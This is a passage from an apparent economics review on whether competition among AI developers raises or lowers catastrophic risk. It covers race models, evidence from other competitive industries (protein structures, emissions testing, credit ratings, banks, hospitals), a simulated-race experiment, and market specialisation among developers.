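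Extra developers can even make the industry safer if the danger depends only on the least careful of them. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) analyses this case with a model in which each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. A developer that is more careful than the least careful one gives up power without reducing the danger, so all of them end up equally reckless.

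A developer's gain from slightly loosening its restrictions is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of developers. This falls from 1/4 with two developers to 2/9 with three and 4/25 with five, because a small advantage is less likely to decide a contest with more entrants. Each developer's loss from a catastrophe is the same however many developers there are. Polborn concludes that two developers are the worst case, provided that no developer values winning more than avoiding a catastrophe. A single developer would take no risk, because it has no competitors.

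In one of Polborn's illustrations, the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, and a developer with restrictions 10% looser than a lone rival's is 17 times as likely to win. His formula gives a 42% chance of catastrophe with two developers and 32% with five. The second figure is too low, because the formula ensures only that no developer gains by departing slightly from the common level of restrictions. At 32%, one of five developers could loosen its restrictions by a tenth, raise its chance of winning from 20% to 81%, and be better off. That stops being true only when the common risk reaches about 38%. So going from two developers to five lowers the risk in this example by about four percentage points, not ten. Polborn's result also describes the best equilibrium, and it is an equilibrium too for all developers to be completely reckless, however many there are.

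Which of these models fits better depends on how a catastrophe would happen. If each developer's AI systems could separately cause an accident, the dangers add up, and Gan's second version fits better. Polborn's assumption fits a flaw that all developers share and that appears at some level of power, since the developer that goes furthest would trigger it for everyone. But even then, safety takes staff and computing power, while Polborn's developers give up only strength by being careful. When he and his co-authors made safety compete with speed for a fixed pool of resources, adding firms increased the danger.

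### If every finding were public

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes an arrangement that removes the race without reducing the number of developers or limiting their speed. If every developer immediately publishes all its findings about capability, they all work from the same frontier and nobody can get ahead.

The hazard externality disappears too. If one of three developers does more research, the shared frontier advances a third as much as if all three had. The developer gets a third of the time saved and bears a third of the added hazard. This is the same trade-off the whole industry faces, so the hurdle falls to *r* and the average research share to 0.06%, as under a common rule. Removing the contest while keeping the frontiers separate would leave the share at 0.33%.

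Gan lists three ways in which real releases fall short of this ideal:

- They come late. A developer that publishes after four months has a four-month head start, which at Gan's κ multiplies its odds against a rival by 1.35.
- Developers keep some research private, and private research restores the reward for speed.
- Foreign rivals can read what domestic developers publish. Gan leaves this out of the model.

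The open-weight models on the market are further from the ideal than this list suggests. Publishing a model's parameters doesn't give others the method for training the next one, and the leading developers keep even the parameters of their best models private.

Gan's model also leaves out two drawbacks of publication. It defines catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so it excludes deliberate harm by people who use published work. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, list this misuse among the main drawbacks of open-source AI, even though open-source AI reduces their worries about monopoly. Investors also have less reason to pay for research if no developer can profit from a lead. That would slow the race further, but developers would need another source of money for both capability and safety work.

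### What fewer developers would gain and cost

These models give some support to consolidation, in which governments would allow or encourage developers to merge. In Gan's scenario, going from four developers to three lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 81% to 75%, and going to two lowers it to 53%. With a single developer, the hurdle is *r*, as it is under a common rule, and the chance falls to 6%. Most of the benefit comes from the last two mergers, which are the hardest to defend on other grounds. In Polborn's model, two is the most dangerous number of developers, so the model gives no reason to stop there.

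Even the single developer in these models weighs its profits only against the loss of its own business, and Gan notes that the common-rule benchmark leaves out losses to everyone else. If a catastrophe would harm the public a hundred times as much as the company, the company would still stop delaying once another month of delay no longer benefited it, long before the public would want it to.

The models leave out the harms of consolidation. Gan's, for example, has no prices or customer demand. Vipra and Korinek argue that a dominant developer could restrict supply, charge more, and extend its power into the industries that build on its models. They expect this to increase inequality and concentrate economic power. They also warn of a single point of failure. If most of the economy runs on one model or a few, a single flaw can affect hospitals, banks and software companies at the same time,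 whereas a more varied industry would lose only some of its services.

Another of their concerns, regulatory capture, weakens the safety argument itself. A monopolist needs outside limits because its own losses are smaller than the public's. But a company on which the whole economy depends is well placed to influence the officials who would set those limits. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites critics with a related fear, that government efforts to slow AI would mainly protect the profits of established firms.

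Vipra and Korinek accept that concentration may also make developers give more weight to safety risks, because they have less pressure to release early. They argued in 2023 that the frontier would tend towards monopoly, since training costs are high and serving one more customer costs little. So far that hasn't happened, and the frontier seems to have become more crowded, judging by Epoch AI's scores. For the leading models they recommend regulation like that of public utilities, and measures to keep the market open to new entrants. Keeping the market open conflicts with the safety case for monopoly, because an incumbent that could lose its position to a newcomer has a reason to hurry, even if it has no rivals today.

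Consolidation within one country also leaves foreign rivals in the race. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* expects that merging the Western projects would end racing among them and suggests that a single project might be easier to protect from theft. But it finds the effect on competition with China unclear, because the United States might speed up or slow down after a merger, and China might speed up in response. It also asks whether rivalry sometimes produces "races to the top" on safety, which a merger would end.

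Who the next developer is can also matter more than how many there are. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list both consolidation and the entry of a cautious public developer among the policies that can improve welfare in some environments. According to UChicago Harris, a government-backed project that put safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and lead private firms to be more careful. Such a project would add a developer and still lower the danger, provided that the government kept it cautious when it began to fall behind.

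## Competition and safety in other industries

Nobody can test these predictions on AI because there is only one AI industry, it has had a handful of leading developers for only a few years, and much else changed as their number grew. Economists have studied other fields where the number of competitors or the intensity of competition varied between places or projects. Their results help identify the conditions under which rivalry makes people more or less careful, but they cannot forecast the effect of adding another AI developer.

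### Racing to publish protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They usually work in secret, and the team that publishes first gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data. The scores measure the quality of a team's work, regardless of how important the protein is.

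Hill and Stein could not observe how much competition each team feared, so they used a protein's known features, such as its species and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how often other scientists would cite its structure. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th (about 10% against 6%). Teams also finished the structures of these proteins two and a half months sooner, and the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

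Controlling for proteins' size and complexity, in case promising ones are harder to work on, reduced the estimate by only a tenth. Hill and Stein also studied structural-genomics groups, government-funded teams that try to cover as many proteins as possible and publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. The quality of these groups' structures also fell as a protein's promise rose, but less steeply than in other laboratories. The difference between the two declines, 0.4 standard deviations, is Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the effect of competition. These groups resemble the cautious public developer described above, but the study doesn't test whether their presence made other laboratories more careful.

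The direct comparison is much less convincing. Teams that turned out to be in a race finished five months sooner than others, but the quality of their work was only 0.018 standard deviations lower, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Hill and Stein reply that a race identified afterwards is a poor measure of the threat a team felt at the time. If that noise were the only problem, both estimates should have grown by the same factor when they predicted competition from whether a protein was human. Instead, the estimate for time grew twelvefold and the one for quality almost four-hundredfold. Sampling error explains only part of that difference, so human proteins may differ in quality for reasons unrelated to racing.

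A survey experiment avoids this problem by assigning competition at random. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. Those told that a rival was almost certainly working on it expected to take 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that a rival was unlikely. The first group also planned slightly fewer quality checks, with a score 3.4% lower. Only about a tenth of the scientists contacted responded, and their answers concerned a hypothetical project. Still, a survey of 8,237 researchers found similar patterns in most other fields. Overall, the evidence that competition makes scientists hurry is stronger than the evidence that it makes their work much worse.

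Scientists hurry to publish first even though losing is far from ruinous. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish. So rivals can rush even without the winner-take-all contest that the basic race model assumes.

### Lenient emissions tests

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions standards. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete on price, but they can please customers by passing cars that should fail. A customer whose car fails is 11% less likely to return the next year, and the garage may lose years of repair work.

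Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. They counted each garage's competitors within 0.2 miles and controlled for the car's model, age and mileage, the area and the year. Each additional competitor was associated with a pass rate 0.09 percentage points higher. Since only 7% of cars fail, this is equivalent to about one in every 80 failing cars passing instead. The first competitor had about three times the average effect, and the pass rate kept rising with each competitor up to the fifth or sixth.

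The best evidence of cheating comes from comparing older and newer cars. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before a test, but this leaves some of the car's self-checks incomplete. The rules allowed two incomplete checks for cars built from 1996 to 2000 and only one for newer cars, which made cheating on newer cars harder. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had no measurable effect on the pass rate of the newer ones. Competition also had no measurable effect on the pass rate of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

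Another check, on garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, is more troubling. These garages have no customers to please, so the number of garages nearby should not affect their pass rates. But Bennett and colleagues' estimates imply that the rates fell by 0.8 percentage points for each garage nearby, nine times the size of the main effect. They treat this as support for their argument because the rates did not rise, but the fall may mean that crowded neighbourhoods differ from others in ways that the controls miss. They acknowledge that they cannot definitively show causation.

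New garages responded about four times as strongly to each competitor as established ones, and the paper also describes them as leading the race to the bottom. But new garages were stricter than established garages when neither had competitors, and by the paper's estimates they became more lenient only when they had at least five competitors.

There is similar evidence for carmakers. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that found more cheating on emissions where competition was fiercer. The researchers measured competition by a carmaker's market share and by the number of close substitutes for each model.

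### A third credit-rating agency

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used differences in Fitch's growth across industries to study the effect of competition.

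Where Fitch had a larger market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings predicted bond yields and defaults less well. In one of Becker and Milbourn's estimates, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. They were 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

The companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings, while investors use them for free. An agency therefore gains from pleasing issuers, but it also needs a reputation for accuracy. Becker and Milbourn suggest that Fitch's growth reduced the future profits the older agencies could expect from a good reputation, so they had less reason to protect it. They also consider whether issuers were shopping around for the best rating, but this explanation is less likely because Moody's and S&P rated nearly every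 bond that Fitch did.

Fitch chose which industries to expand in, so its market share could reflect something else about those industries. Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's growth and an industry's borrowing or profits, and they got similar results when they used its 1995 share to predict its later share. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, accounted for unobserved differences between industries in a different way and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings.

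The effect may also depend on who the rival is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examines ratings of government debt from 2000 to 2016. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share, even though DBRS seems to have been relatively lenient. Pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

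### The dispute over banks

Economists disagree about whether competition makes banks safer. Keeley argued in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) that competition makes banks riskier by reducing their *charter value*, the future profits that a bank loses if it fails. Deposit insurance adds to the problem because depositors who expect the government to repay them have little reason to avoid a risky bank.

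Suppose a gamble gives a bank an even chance of earning 10 or failing. If the bank's future profits are worth 4, the gamble is worth 5 − 2 = 3 to the bank's owners. If those profits are worth 20, the gamble is worth 5 − 10 = −5, and the owners refuse it.

Keeley found that large American banks with more market power held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought these banks were safer. But he measured market power as the ratio of a bank's market value to the book value of its assets. Good management could raise that ratio and make a bank safer even if competition had no effect.

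Boyd and De Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, pointed out that competition also changes what borrowers do. A bank with few rivals can charge more for loans, and borrowers who owe more interest have a reason to choose riskier projects. More of them then default, so less competition can make banks more likely to fail. In 2006, they and Jalal tested this theory on about 2,500 American banks and on banks in 134 other countries, and found that banks were more likely to fail in more concentrated markets. This is indirect evidence, because a market with few banks can still be competitive.

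Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, pointed out that lower interest rates also reduce a bank's income from borrowers who repay, and this income cushions its losses. In their model, adding banks to a very concentrated market can make failure less likely, but adding more eventually makes it more likely. Keeley and his critics could therefore both be right, but about markets with different numbers of banks.

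### When hospital competition saved lives

England's National Health Service has introduced competition between hospitals twice, with opposite results. In the 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts from public buyers, who could see waiting times but had little information on death rates. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that hospitals facing more competition cut waiting times, but more of their heart-attack patients died.

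From 2006, patients in England could choose their hospital, the government fixed prices, and more information about quality was public. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared changes in deaths and costs in areas with more and less scope for competition, and found that competition saved lives without raising costs.

These studies don't show which part of the second reform mattered, because it changed the prices, the buyers and the information together. It is also unclear how competition would have reduced deaths from heart attacks, since ambulances usually take these patients to a nearby hospital and the patients rarely choose which one. Competition for planned operations could have reduced their deaths only by improving hospitals more generally.

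### What decides the direction

Hospitals after 2006 and New York garages both competed at fixed prices, but patients want to survive, while the owner of a polluting car wants it to pass its emissions test. AI developers have both kinds of customer. A company that uses a model to handle its records wants the model to keep them secret, so competition could improve that kind of safety. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack is more like the car owner. Many other customers gain little from a safeguard against biological weapons, and it slows them down if it blocks harmless requests.

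Buyers must also be able to see and reward safety. The first hospital reform rewarded short waits because buyers could see them. Credit ratings are harder to judge, since defaults are rare and may come years later. Customers of AI developers notice everyday errors quickly, but they have even less evidence than bond investors when judging the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe. Published measurements may not be enough. The Protein Data Bank publishes quality scores for every structure, yet scientists still rush because they get credit for being first.

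Who bears the harm also matters. A garage owner breathes only a tiny part of the pollution from the cars the garage wrongly passes, and deposit insurance shifts some of the cost of a bank's failure to others. Most of the loss from AI-assisted fraud likewise falls on people other than the developer. A large enough catastrophe would harm the developer too, which gives it a reason for care that the garage lacks, but it may not be able to repair the damage. In structural biology, by contrast, later teams solved proteins again and recovered about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing, at a cost Hill and Stein put at $1.5–8.8 billion since 1971.

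Firms can be more careful when they have future profits to lose, as Keeley argued for banks and Becker and Milbourn for rating agencies. New garages have less future profit to protect, and 40% of those in the New York study closed within a year. The leading AI developers resemble established banks in having valuable businesses to lose. But a bank with a protected local market can keep its profits without innovating before its rivals, whereas part of an AI developer's expected profit may depend on staying ahead, like the leader's prize in Gan's model. That part of the profit encourages speed.

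Competition does less damage where cheating is difficult. The stricter rule for newer cars seems to have removed competition's effect on test results, even though the garages had the same rivals and reasons to please their customers. New York also audited every garage at least once in 2010 and revoked 66 licences. AI developers have more freedom than the garages did, because they largely decide for themselves which tests to run and what result is good enough for release.

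## Leaders, followers and what they know of each other

In the basic race model, a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, so a tie is the most dangerous position and a follower far behind does no harm. The model leaves out luck, secrecy and developers' ability to react to rivals. When a model includes these, a follower can cause much of the danger, and a wide lead can make the leader less willing to wait.

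### Luck and the follower's gamble

The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues allows for luck in who wins, which matters less as the decisiveness *m* of the race rises. Suppose that two teams know each other's capability, and that each finds a rival's win as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1). A team's expected payoff is then its safety level *s* times its chance of winning, *p*. More safety makes a win less likely to end in disaster, but it also makes winning less likely. The two effects balance when

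*s* = 1/[*m*(1 − *p*)]

Two equally capable teams each have an even chance of winning, so both choose *s* = 2/*m*. When *m* = 5, *s* is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. In the basic model, the same two teams would take no precautions.

If one team leads by 0.5 in capability, the condition gives a safety level of 0.64 for the leader and 0.29 for the follower. The chance of disaster falls to 47%, so a clear lead still makes the race safer. But the follower wins 31% of the time, and almost half of the risk comes from those wins. In the basic model, a follower that far behind never wins, so its low safety level adds no risk.

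*Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a gap between two states racing to deploy a technology can also make the race more dangerous. If the states are very hostile and the follower is fairly capable, the follower gambles on a risky version of the technology, and the shared danger falls if it catches up. The paper compares this follower to a runner just far enough behind that only a short cut could win the race, whereas runners who are level have less need to cheat and those at the back have given up. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is very weak, the follower uses a risky version only if it catches up, so the uneven race is safer.

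### A leader that waits

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can slow down or speed up whenever they like. Each chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). One unit of capability is what a firm gains in a year at full speed. The *safety threshold*, the highest level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises by *g* units a year, where *g* is between 0 and 1.

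There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, both firms face a shared risk of a catastrophe that would permanently end their profits, and this risk may grow as the leading firm moves further above the threshold. A pause doesn't remove the risk immediately, because existing models stay above the threshold until safety catches up.

*Pacing* means deliberately advancing capabilities more slowly than one could, so that safety work can keep up. In the paper's pacing strategy, the follower races until it catches up with the leader. The leader may race a little further, then stops and waits for the follower or for safety to catch up. If the leader is already on the threshold, it moves along the threshold at speed *g*. Once both firms are level with each other and with the threshold, they both advance at speed *g*.

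Each firm's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at the smaller rate β with its rival's. If both race, their profits grow by α − β a year. If both pace, profits grow by only *g*(α − β), but there is no danger. With a discount rate *r* and a constant hazard *h* above the threshold, a pair that starts level on the threshold can expect, per unit of current yearly profit:

- 1/[*r* − *g*(α − β)] from pacing
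- 1/[*r* + *h* − (α − β)] from racing

Pacing is at least as good as racing if the yearly hazard *h* ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β). With *g* = 0.5 and α − β = 0.1, racing adds five percentage points to yearly growth, so pacing is better if the hazard is above 5% a year.

This is also the lowest hazard at which pacing can be an equilibrium. Below it, either firm could race alone and do at least as well as if both raced. Racing stops being an equilibrium at a second cut-off, (1 − *g*)α. This cut-off is higher because a firm that slows down falls behind if its rival never slows. A firm that slows to speed *g* for a year gives up (1 − *g*) units of capability, each worth α in later profit, so it gains from slowing only if the hazard it avoids outweighs that loss.

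The table uses invented values of α = 0.3, β = 0.2 and *r* = 0.15. Its last two columns show each firm's expected payoff when the two are level, measured in years of current profit.

| Hazard above the threshold | Equilibria | Example | Both race | Both pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing only | 3% | 12.5 | 10 |
| 5% to 15% | Racing and pacing | 10% | 6.7 | 10 |
| Above 15% | Pacing only | 20% | 4 | 10 |

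In the middle range, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve that alone. The paper gives an example, with different numbers, of a firm on the threshold with a small lead. The firm earns 0.345 per unit of current profit if it races, and 0.340 if it waits for its rival to catch up and the rival then keeps racing. By the paper's formulas, it would earn 0.370 if the rival joined it in pacing. Whether the leader waits therefore depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up.

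A wide lead discourages pacing in this range. A leader that waits at the threshold reaches the steady profits of pacing together only after it has gradually lost its advantage. In the table's example with a 10% hazard, a leader one year ahead can expect 8.4 years of current profit from waiting and 6.7 from racing on, so it waits. A leader three years ahead would not be caught for six years if it waited, which makes waiting worth only 6.5, so it races for good. The leader switches from waiting to racing at a lead of about 2.7 years.

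In the basic race model, a larger lead makes the leader more willing to slow down, because it competes for a single prize and gains nothing from winning by a large margin. It can use its whole lead to work on safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a lead brings in extra profit for as long as it lasts, so a company far ahead gives up more profit by waiting. If real developers' profits behave like this, a merger that widened the leader's advantage could make it less willing to slow down.

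Pacing also fails if safety has fallen too far behind. Two evenly matched firms above the threshold earn no growth during a pause and remain in danger throughout. In the 10% example, they pause only if safety can catch up within about 3.2 years.

Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all widen the range in which pacing is an equilibrium. The results so far assume that firms' strategies depend only on their current positions. If strategies can also depend on past actions, each firm can threaten to race forever after any breach. At hazards up to the upper cut-off, this threat sustains pacing exactly when pacing leaves firms better off than racing.

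Memory also lets the firms cooperate in a less welcome way, by taking turns to develop above the threshold. In part of the middle range, which includes the 10% example, both firms can profit more from this than from pacing, but the public would bear the danger without necessarily sharing the profits.

In the model, both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is, and it rises at the same speed however much they spend on safety. Real developers can't measure the threshold exactly. If two of them disagreed about how much capability is safe, they would also disagree about when to pause, and each might mistake the other's honest error for a breach.

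### Progress that a rival cannot see

Threats can control the pace of development only if a firm notices when its rival speeds up. A developer's best internal model may be well ahead of its public one, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also considers a fixed lag between building a capability and releasing it, where rivals see only what a firm has released.

Suppose a firm secretly races while its rival keeps to a fraction *g* of full speed. If the rival takes *L* years to respond, the firm builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* years of full-speed progress, so a longer lag increases the gain from cheating. If *g* is 0.5 and the lag is one year, the lead is half a year. The rival can then race too, but it cannot catch up because both firms are moving at full speed.

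The higher the hazard, the longer the lag at which firms can sustain pacing. With the values in the table, the paper's formula gives a maximum lag of six months at a hazard of 5.5% a year, one year at 6%, and almost six years at 10%. Above 15%, firms pace whatever the lag, because each would do so even if its rival never retaliated. Secrecy therefore matters most when the hazard is barely high enough to justify pacing. Both firms racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, because neither can lower the frontier by slowing down alone.

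Developers may therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. The paper suggests embedding an evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models, in the company. The paper's model probably understates the value of such an evaluator, because in the model a capability creates no danger before release. METR has published an assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies run internally, and an outside evaluator could look for those risks as well as cheating.

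### Stopping for good

In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, from July 2026, a firm advances at full speed until it stops, and can never restart. Danger comes only from advancing the frontier, so it ends once both firms have stopped. The firms then keep profiting from what they have built. The model would suit a catastrophe that happens when AI crosses some unknown level of capability.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how far the race goes. A firm whose rival has stopped gains from further progress only while the proportional rise in its profits exceeds the hazard. Once the hazard is higher, each firm would stop as soon as the other did. Both know this, so either can then end the race by stopping first.

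Competition raises the ceiling on progress. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by a factor of e^0.4 with each unit of progress. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.3, and winning customers from an equal rival adds another 0.5. The ceiling is 3.5 units of progress, where the hazard reaches 0.8, the sum of the two rates. If customers didn't respond to differences in capability, both firms would stop after 1.0 unit, where the hazard reaches 0.3.

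Now suppose each firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. The firm that stops first stays at its current level while its rival keeps advancing, and the danger continues until the rival finds out. If the average delay is too long, stopping first is never worthwhile against a rival that races until it hears the news. Both firms racing forever is then an equilibrium, which makes a catastrophe certain, though other equilibria exist in which they stop.

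For profits that depend on capability as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and a constant hazard *h* greater than α, the longest average delay that rules out racing forever is

(*h* − α + β)/(*r*α)

Fudenberg and Koh use *h* = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and *r* = 0.1, which gives a limit of 15 years. Few developers could hide a complete halt for that long, but the example assumes an extreme hazard, with a 63% chance of catastrophe in the first year. At *h* = 0.6, the limit is seven years, so here too cooperation is easier when the technology is more dangerous.

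With shorter delays, the firms face a *war of attrition*, in which each side holds out hoping the other will give way first. Both want the race to end, but the firm that stops second ends up with the better technology. Its extra advantage is limited to what it can build before the news arrives, while every month of holding out exposes both firms to danger. When news travels very fast, holding out is therefore hardly worthwhile, and Fudenberg and Koh prove that the expected overshoot beyond the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

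Faster news can also do harm if the firms don't trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a rival may be a type that never stops, whatever the danger. Two sensible firms could plan to stop on the same date, but each would be tempted to keep going until it had confirmed that the other had stopped. With fast news, a firm wouldn't have to keep going for long to find out, so the plan may collapse. One firm could instead stop first and rely on the other to follow, which fast news makes safer.

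There can be a range of intermediate delays at which neither way of stopping works. In the example with *h* = 1, suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is sensible. They can stop together if the average delay is more than 2.3 years, and one can stop first if it is less than about seven months. In between, sensible firms race until there is a catastrophe. There would be no such gap if the firms trusted each other more. Judging by these illustrative numbers, slightly better monitoring could be worse than none if it only tempts developers to wait for proof.

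### Knowing how strong a rival is

Knowing how capable a rival is differs from knowing whether it has stopped. Armstrong and colleagues earlier claimed that a race becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that publishing capabilities is usually safer than each team knowing only its own.

In their model, when teams' capabilities are published, teams that discover they are far apart compete less, while teams that discover they are close cut back on safety. If any lead guarantees a win, equal teams give up every precaution. If luck also affects the outcome, they keep some precautions, so discovering a tie does less damage. When capabilities are private, a weak team cannot tell whether it is far behind, so it goes on taking risks in the hope that its rival is weak too.

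Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the wartime race for the atomic bomb, in which the American government didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

An early draft of the same work, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), traces the older result to two assumptions, that the team with the higher score always wins and that only the winner's safety matters. The first assumption accounts for the reversal. Relaxing the second makes the race more dangerous however much the teams know, partly because the losers are often the less careful teams.

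The draft says the older result requires extreme decisiveness, but its own example suggests otherwise. With an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public information is more dangerous than private once decisiveness (*m*) exceeds about 6. At that value, a lead of 0.1 gives only a 65% chance of winning, so luck still matters a lot. A team that dropped every precaution against an equally capable and fully careful rival would win more than 99% of the time. Nobody has estimated *m* for AI, so we can't tell from the model which effect is stronger in practice.

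It also does not support openness in every case. As in the basic model, complete ignorance is still at least as safe as publication. Publication reduces the danger on average, across all the gaps between developers that it might reveal, but publishing that two developers are nearly level may make them less careful.

### People in a simulated race

Experiments can at least test whether people respond to rivals and the gaps between them as the models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and paired them as competing companies. In each round, each chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in that round: 2.4 rather than 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 rather than 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe.

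The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied companies split it. The winner or tied companies could then lose everything they had earned in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which a company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

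These rules give companies a strong reason to be unsafe even at the 90% maximum. In a nine-round race, two companies that always chose Safe would each earn 59. If one chose Unsafe just once and the other didn't react, its tiny lead would win it the whole prize, as in the basic race model. Its risk of a setback would be only 10%, so its expected earnings would be 99.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses in advance, and the data supported none of them. Participants were no more careful with a 90% maximum than with 60%, and their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results, and the paper's account of that group is inconsistent. According to a figure caption, unsafe choices were more common at 60% and 90% than at 10%, but the signs of the test statistics and regression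 coefficients indicate that they were less common.

The findings about rivals and position come from exploratory regressions on 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. In the fullest version, for a participant who had chosen Safe and whose position was average, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round (coefficient 0.607, *p* = 0.002). This association is positive and significant in all four main regressions that include it.

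The evidence that falling behind makes people unsafe is weaker. In the same regression, after a round in which both companies chose Safe, each step of lead went with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe (coefficient −0.296, *p* = 0.048). After a round in which only the participant chose Unsafe, the coefficients add up to +0.170, so being further ahead went with more unsafe choices. Leaving out the participant's first-round choice weakens the −0.296 coefficient to −0.238 (*p* = 0.113). In the regressions without interaction terms, the coefficient for lead is positive (0.065 or 0.106) but not significant at the 5% level.

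One likely reason the sign changes is that unsafe choices put a company ahead. People who often choose Unsafe therefore tend to be in the lead, which hides any tendency to become more careful when leading. A different kind of regression, which the researchers planned in advance to test attitudes to risk, gives coefficients of 0.282 for the rival's unsafe choice and −0.286 for a step of lead. Both are just short of significance at the 5% level (*p* = 0.057 and 0.064). Fernández Domingos and Han caution that none of these associations isolates cause and effect.

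They also built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. Two of the strategies copy the rival's last move. The model roughly reproduces the differences between the groups, but only with weak selection and frequent random changes of strategy, so the fit adds little evidence that participants were copying each other.

The experiment also leaves out the shared danger that is central to the theoretical models. A setback hurt only the company that suffered it, so a rival's recklessness mattered to participants only because it might help the rival win the prize. Since a losing company could not have a setback, a participant who was well behind could choose Unsafe at almost no risk. A real developer that fell behind could still cause an accident, and would still suffer if the leader caused one.

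## Differences between developers in products, openness and caution

In most of the race models above, developers differ only in capability. Differences in customers, caution and openness also affect how much a developer gains by hurrying and how much harm one careless company can do.

### Different customers

Companies compete hardest when buyers see their products as interchangeable. Economists measure this *substitutability* with a number, γ, that runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses γ in a standard model of firms that choose how much to produce. In this model, when one of two firms cuts its costs, its rival loses γ/2 units of sales for every unit the first firm gains. The rival's loss is 0.1 units if γ is 0.2 and 0.45 units if γ is 0.9.

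Developers are less likely to get stuck in a race that neither wants when their customers overlap less. In the earlier example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's profits grew at a rate of 0.3 with its own progress and fell at 0.2 with its rival's. Suppose that 0.2 of the 0.3 is taken from the rival and the other 0.1 comes from growth in the market. Racing is then an equilibrium unless the hazard above the safety threshold exceeds 15% a year. If the products differed enough that a firm took only 0.05 from its rival, that cut-off would fall to 7.5%, and the two firms would no longer be stuck in the race at a hazard of 10%.

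Some developers have specialised. *Anthropic IPO Preview* cites a November 2025 survey of 495 American business decision-makers, which put Anthropic's share of business spending on language models at 40%, and its share of spending on coding at 54%. Menlo Ventures, which ran the survey, is an investor in Anthropic. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that customers have built the company's coding tool so deeply into their software and compliance systems that they would keep it even if a rival had a better model.

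That protection has limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on Anthropic's filing before it sold shares to the public, notes that the company's revenue growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter. He partly attributes this to a period when customers preferred OpenAI's models, though others attribute it to seasonal effects.

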